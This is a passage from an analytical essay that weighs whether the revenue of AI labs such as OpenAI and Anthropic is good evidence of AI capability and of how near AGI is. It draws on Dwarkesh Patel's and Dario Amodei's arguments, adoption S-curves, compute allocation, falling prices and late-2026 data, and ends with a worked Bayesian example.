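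Patel wrote that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too small by a factor of 10,000, which was an exaggeration even then. The table compares the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with two estimates of wages. The lower is the smallest figure that could count as "tens of trillions", and the higher is the $50 trillion that Patel gave for all human wages in the Amodei interview.

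| | $30 billion (start of 2026) | $131 billion (end of October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of $10 trillion | 333 times larger | 76 times larger |
| Wages of $50 trillion | 1,667 times larger | 382 times larger |
| Orders of magnitude | 2.5 to 3.2 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

A gap of four orders of magnitude would have required wages of about $300 trillion, nearly three times the size of the world economy. The correction doesn't refute the argument, since a factor of 76 is still large. But if low revenue was evidence of low capability, then the gap shrinking by more than three-quarters in ten months is evidence of rising capability.

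Revenue has also outpaced the essay's forecast. Patel expected that by 2030 AI models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars and there would be significant progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. If revenue kept growing at the slow pace of August to October 2026, the two labs would pass $200 billion in the spring of 2027.

The argument overlooks the difference between what firms would be willing to pay and what they would have to pay. A firm might be willing to pay $100,000 a year for an AI accountant, but if five labs sell equally good ones that cost $5,000 a year to run, the price will fall towards $5,000. Human-level AI could then replace trillions of dollars of wages while earning far less than that in revenue. A shortage of chips would limit this effect for a while, because firms would bid up the price of the few AI workers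 available. AI has not replaced wages on a scale that suggests human-level AI is already on sale, so Patel's conclusion about the models of 2025 seems right even though the number was wrong.

### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

The usual reply is that firms take time to adopt even very useful technology. Amodei describes two fast curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. Any programmer can start using Claude Code at once, but a large food company may start many months after a start-up because the food company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, its leaders justify spending perhaps $50 million, and its managers plan how 3,000 developers will use it.

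Patel calls this explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky. An employer cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones, and a new employee needs months to learn the job. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and the company could run many copies of one that had already worked well. The essay also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly and that AGI should be able to do the same.

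The comparison with hiring is persuasive about training and selection but less so about permission. Companies already have contracts, passwords, insurance and lines of responsibility for human staff, but they are still working out who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake and which records it may see. Privacy rules also seem to limit AI use in some jobs, such as medical secretary. More capable AI might solve some of these problems for companies, but it couldn't change privacy laws.

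Patel had tried for years to use the models for simple text jobs, such as picking the best clips from an interview transcript. Their work was perhaps seven out of ten, and he could not help them improve over time as he could an employee, so he still hired people. He thinks programming is an exception because the existing code records what a new programmer would otherwise need months to learn.

Amodei and Patel disagree less about the AI of early 2026 than this exchange suggests. Amodei did not think Anthropic had AGI, and said that if it did, everyone in Washington would know. They disagree about how much AI can earn without learning on the job. Amodei thinks existing methods can generate trillions of dollars of revenue. Patel doubts that AI will change the world greatly without the ability to learn on the job, which he expects to take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level.

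Amodei is also unsure how quickly revenue would follow. He guessed that trillions could arrive one or two years after AI reached the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and would extend that to five years only reluctantly. He has an interest in being optimistic about his own product, but even with a two-year delay, anyone who waited for trillions in sales as evidence of AGI would recognize it two years late.

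Most of the evidence about who is right comes from programming, and it fits both explanations. Models are best at programming, as Patel's explanation requires, but it is also where customers can adopt AI most easily. A better test would be an occupation with few legal barriers where models score well but have no written record of past work to rely on. If AI spending there stays low for years, missing capability is the likelier reason.

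### Better models or more customers

A forecast based on revenue assumes that revenue grows because AI improves, so You and Bye ask how much of the growth comes from progress and how much from diffusion. Diffusion slows after a few years, once most of the likely buyers have the product.

Sales of a single product usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Long-lasting growth often consists of several S-curves added together. AI revenue already seems to contain two of them, one from ChatGPT in 2023 and one from coding agents in late 2025 and 2026.

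In the invented example below, each product can earn ten times as much as the one before. Over five years, each product's sales reach 5, 25, 70, 95 and then 100 percent of their limit. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Chatbots | Coding agents | Office agents | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | | | 0.5 | |
| 2 | 2.5 | | | 2.5 | 5.0 times |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | | 12 | 4.8 times |
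| 4 | 9.5 | 25 | | 34.5 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 130 | 3.8 times |
| 6 | 10 | 95 | 250 | 355 | 2.7 times |
| 7 | 10 | 100 | 700 | 810 | 2.3 times |
| 8 | 10 | 100 | 950 | 1,060 | 1.3 times |

Total revenue grows quickly as long as new products keep arriving. In year 4, growth falls to 2.9 times, which looks like the start of maturity. In year 5, it rises to 3.8 times if office agents succeed, or drops to 2.3 times if they fail, then to 1.3 times in year 6. Nobody could tell from the first four years of revenue which will happen, because it depends on whether AI will soon be good enough to do office work, which is what the revenue forecast was supposed to help us predict.

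Sales by model partly show how much revenue growth comes from better models and how much from wider adoption of existing ones. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This share overstates the role of progress, because many customers switch to the newest model even when the old one would have served them just as well. A cleaner test would be to keep selling one model at a fixed price and track its sales, but no lab has a reason to do that.

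Another objection is that a product can earn a great deal without doing anyone's job. Video games are a large software business, but they don't replace workers or make them more productive. AI companies could also earn money from entertainment, companionship or advertising. Google sells over $320 billion of advertising a year, so hundreds of billions in AI revenue would not prove that AI had automated much work.

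This objection is stronger at $300 billion of annual revenue than at $10 trillion. People have only so much money and time for entertainment, and businesses already provide most of Anthropic's revenue. AI companies could hardly earn $10 trillion unless they took over work that firms now pay people to do.

Both the size of AI revenue and the speed of its growth are evidence of how capable AI is. If AI revenue took 12 years to reach $10 trillion, firms would have had time to build thousands of products around models only a little better than today's. If it took four years, they would have had far less time to do that, and the more plausible explanation would be that AI could do existing jobs with little preparation.

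Critics also complain that extrapolation can make any growing company look revolutionary. A business that earns $1 billion and grows 20 percent a year would overtake the world economy in about 63 years, but nobody concludes that it will. Defenders can answer that AI companies' revenue has grown about 60-fold since the start of 2024 and needs to grow only another 76-fold to reach $10 trillion. That makes the projection less remote, but any reason to expect the growth to continue has to come from evidence about AI itself.

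### How capability can outrun revenue

Labs sometimes use a model internally before they sell it. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026 and announced it on April 7, six weeks later. A six-week delay barely affects a yearly growth rate, but the gap between the models labs use and the ones they sell may be widening. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, revenue would no longer reflect the capability of their best models.

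Labs also have to divide their computing power between customers and research. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and uses 40 to earn $40 billion from customers and 60 for research. It then doubles its computing to 200 units and gives all the increase to research. Its research computing grows from 60 units to 160, while its revenue stays at $40 billion. The lab would appear to have stalled to an outsider who sees only its revenue.

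Falling prices have a similar effect. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of an answer of a given quality falls about 16-fold each year. At that rate, customers would have to buy 16 times as many of these answers each year to keep revenue from them constant. A lab can avoid this only by selling answers that its older or cheaper rivals cannot provide.

Revenue and capability could diverge most when AI helps to build better AI, because the gain doesn't appear in revenue until it leads to a product that customers buy. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's overall work 15 to 20 percent faster, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. From METR's later report, Lifland and colleagues infer that by November AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. These estimates come from different methods and may not measure quite the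 same thing, but the speedup has clearly grown.

Estimates from inside the labs deserve some caution. In the interview, Patel cited a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results every few months when it finishes a new model. That is a reasonable check on whether AI helps at all, but not on how much it helps.

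Competition limits how far revenue can lag behind capability. A lab that withholds a valuable model gives up sales that it needs to pay for computing, and a rival may release something similar. This pressure is strong for Anthropic, which has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing. Withholding models and giving research more computing would therefore explain a lag of months better than one of many years.

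### Late 2026 as a test

Revenue and capability diverged in the second half of 2026. The two labs' combined revenue growth slowed to an annualized 2.4 times from August to October.

Capability grew quickly over the same months. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Progress in mathematics was even faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

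A forecaster who relied on revenue alone would have wrongly concluded in October that AI progress was slowing. They would have made the same mistake if they had used the fit between revenue and Epoch's index to estimate capability. On that fit, Anthropic's 25 percent revenue growth over three months corresponds to a gain of about 1.5 points on the index, well below the 3.75 points expected at the usual pace.

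The case is a limited test because three months is a short period, and unpopular products and price cuts may explain much of Anthropic's weakness before October. The growth rates also measure different things. A model that can work for 20 hours instead of 10 isn't necessarily worth twice as much to a customer, and a model's ability to produce a famous proof is worth almost nothing to an insurance company.

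The explanation in Patel's essay fits these figures well. Patel wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict." Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, and METR's newer tasks also have answers that are easy to check, but much paid work does not have such answers. If this explains the gap, better models will continue to win prizes without a matching rise in sales.

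If Amodei is right that customers need a year or so to make use of what the models of late 2026 can do, revenue growth should recover during 2027. If growth returned to 3 times a year, the two labs' revenue would rise from $131 billion to about $390 billion by October 2027. If revenue only doubled, to about $260 billion, while models kept improving quickly, Patel's explanation would look stronger. Forecasters would first have to check whether the labs had held back their best models, since that could also keep revenue low.

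Even a clear result should change a forecast only moderately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AGI is near. If it is near, she expects revenue to triple over the next year with a probability of 60 percent, because price cuts or withheld models could still hold sales down. If AGI is far off, she puts the probability at 30 percent, because diffusion alone might be enough. By Bayes' rule, a tripling raises her estimate to:

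0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46 percent

If revenue doesn't triple, her estimate falls to 20 percent. With these numbers, a year of sales data shifts her estimate, but a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up research could easily shift it more. A high result would be much more likely if AGI were near than if it were far off, and neither prices nor the pace of adoption would affect the measurement.
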